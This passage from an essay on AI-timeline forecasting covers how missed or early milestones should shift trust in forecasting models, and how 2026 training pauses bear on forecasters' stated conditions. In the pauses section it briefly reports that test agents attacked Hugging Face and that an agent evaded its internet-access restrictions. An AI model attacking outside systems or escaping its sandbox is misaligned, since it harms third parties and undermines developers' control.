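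Most of that gap comes from doubts she already had, but the miss also reduces her confidence in the model from 80% to 75%. The miss had a 70% chance under the model and a 95% chance under the alternative, so it is only weak evidence against the model. If the model had instead put a 90% chance on the event happening by the end of 2027, the same miss would have cut her confidence from 80% to about 30%. A missed date should therefore reduce confidence in a model roughly in proportion to how confidently the model predicted it.

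Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, made an allowance of this kind in August 2026. According to the project, the model with his inputs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. If there is no Automated Coder by January 2030, the chance of one by January 2035 becomes about 67% under the model's forecast and 50% under Halstead's, which widens the gap between them from about 10 points to about 17.

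His forecasts assume the fastest feasible pace, though. If governments had halted development for two of the intervening years, that assumption would have failed, and the absence of an Automated Coder in 2030 would be poor evidence against the model. A missed date is useful for judging this kind of forecast only once it is known whether development went at the assumed pace.

When a milestone arrives early, forecasters should also change how much they trust each forecasting model. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or about ten months at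 METR's slower long-run rate. The experts should therefore have shifted weight towards models that predict faster progress well before AI reached eight hours.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their own training. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most training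 and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are a chance to test the conditions that forecasters had stated:

| Stated condition | After the pauses |
|---|---|
| "No government or self-imposed slowdown" (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) | Broken, if read literally |
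| As fast as is technically feasible (AI Futures Project, August 2026) | Broken, if read literally |
| No substantial deliberate slowdown (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | Probably intact |

The literal readings are too strict to be useful, since a company that delays a training run by a day for a safety test is already going slower than is technically feasible. The word "substantial" in the November condition is more sensible, but the forecasters would need to define it. A workable definition might be that the leading companies together halve the computing power they use on new models for at least six months.

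By that standard, the pauses were small. If a milestone's probability rises by 15 points a year, delaying everything by two weeks lowers that probability by about 0.6 of a point. Other companies were also free to continue. The September pause was broader, but OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, according to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

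The project's forecasters moved their dates earlier after the pauses. Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and the project's August forecasts, published two days before OpenAI announced its first pause, were slightly earlier again. The next revision was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%.

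Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and the median date among those was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

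A result that the model gave a 4% chance should reduce confidence in the model, just as a missed date does. The filtered simulations still depend on the model's other assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also extrapolated several simpler trends, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations support 2027 better than the filtered simulations do, though several depend on the same METR report or on Anthropic's descriptions of its own work.

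The earlier dates don't show that the forecasters ignored the pauses, because their forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. A pause therefore changes them only if it reveals something about the technology, such as that agents have become capable enough to frighten their developers. The pauses should mainly have changed the probability of a slowdown, which the project leaves out of its headline forecasts.

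Another reason to raise the chance of a slowdown is an open letter that Fist and Khan discuss in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* In the letter, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These tools would make a slowdown more feasible, though they could be built and never used. In the earlier mixture, raising the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50% would lower the overall forecast from 44.5% to 37.5%, even if nobody changed their view of the technology.

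The missing number makes it hard to tell how far forecasters disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He doesn't say whether that figure allows for a slowdown, though he adds that pacing or a pause would lengthen timelines. If the project's "likely" means 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of the milestone if one happens, the overall forecast is 48%, which is also somewhat under 50%.
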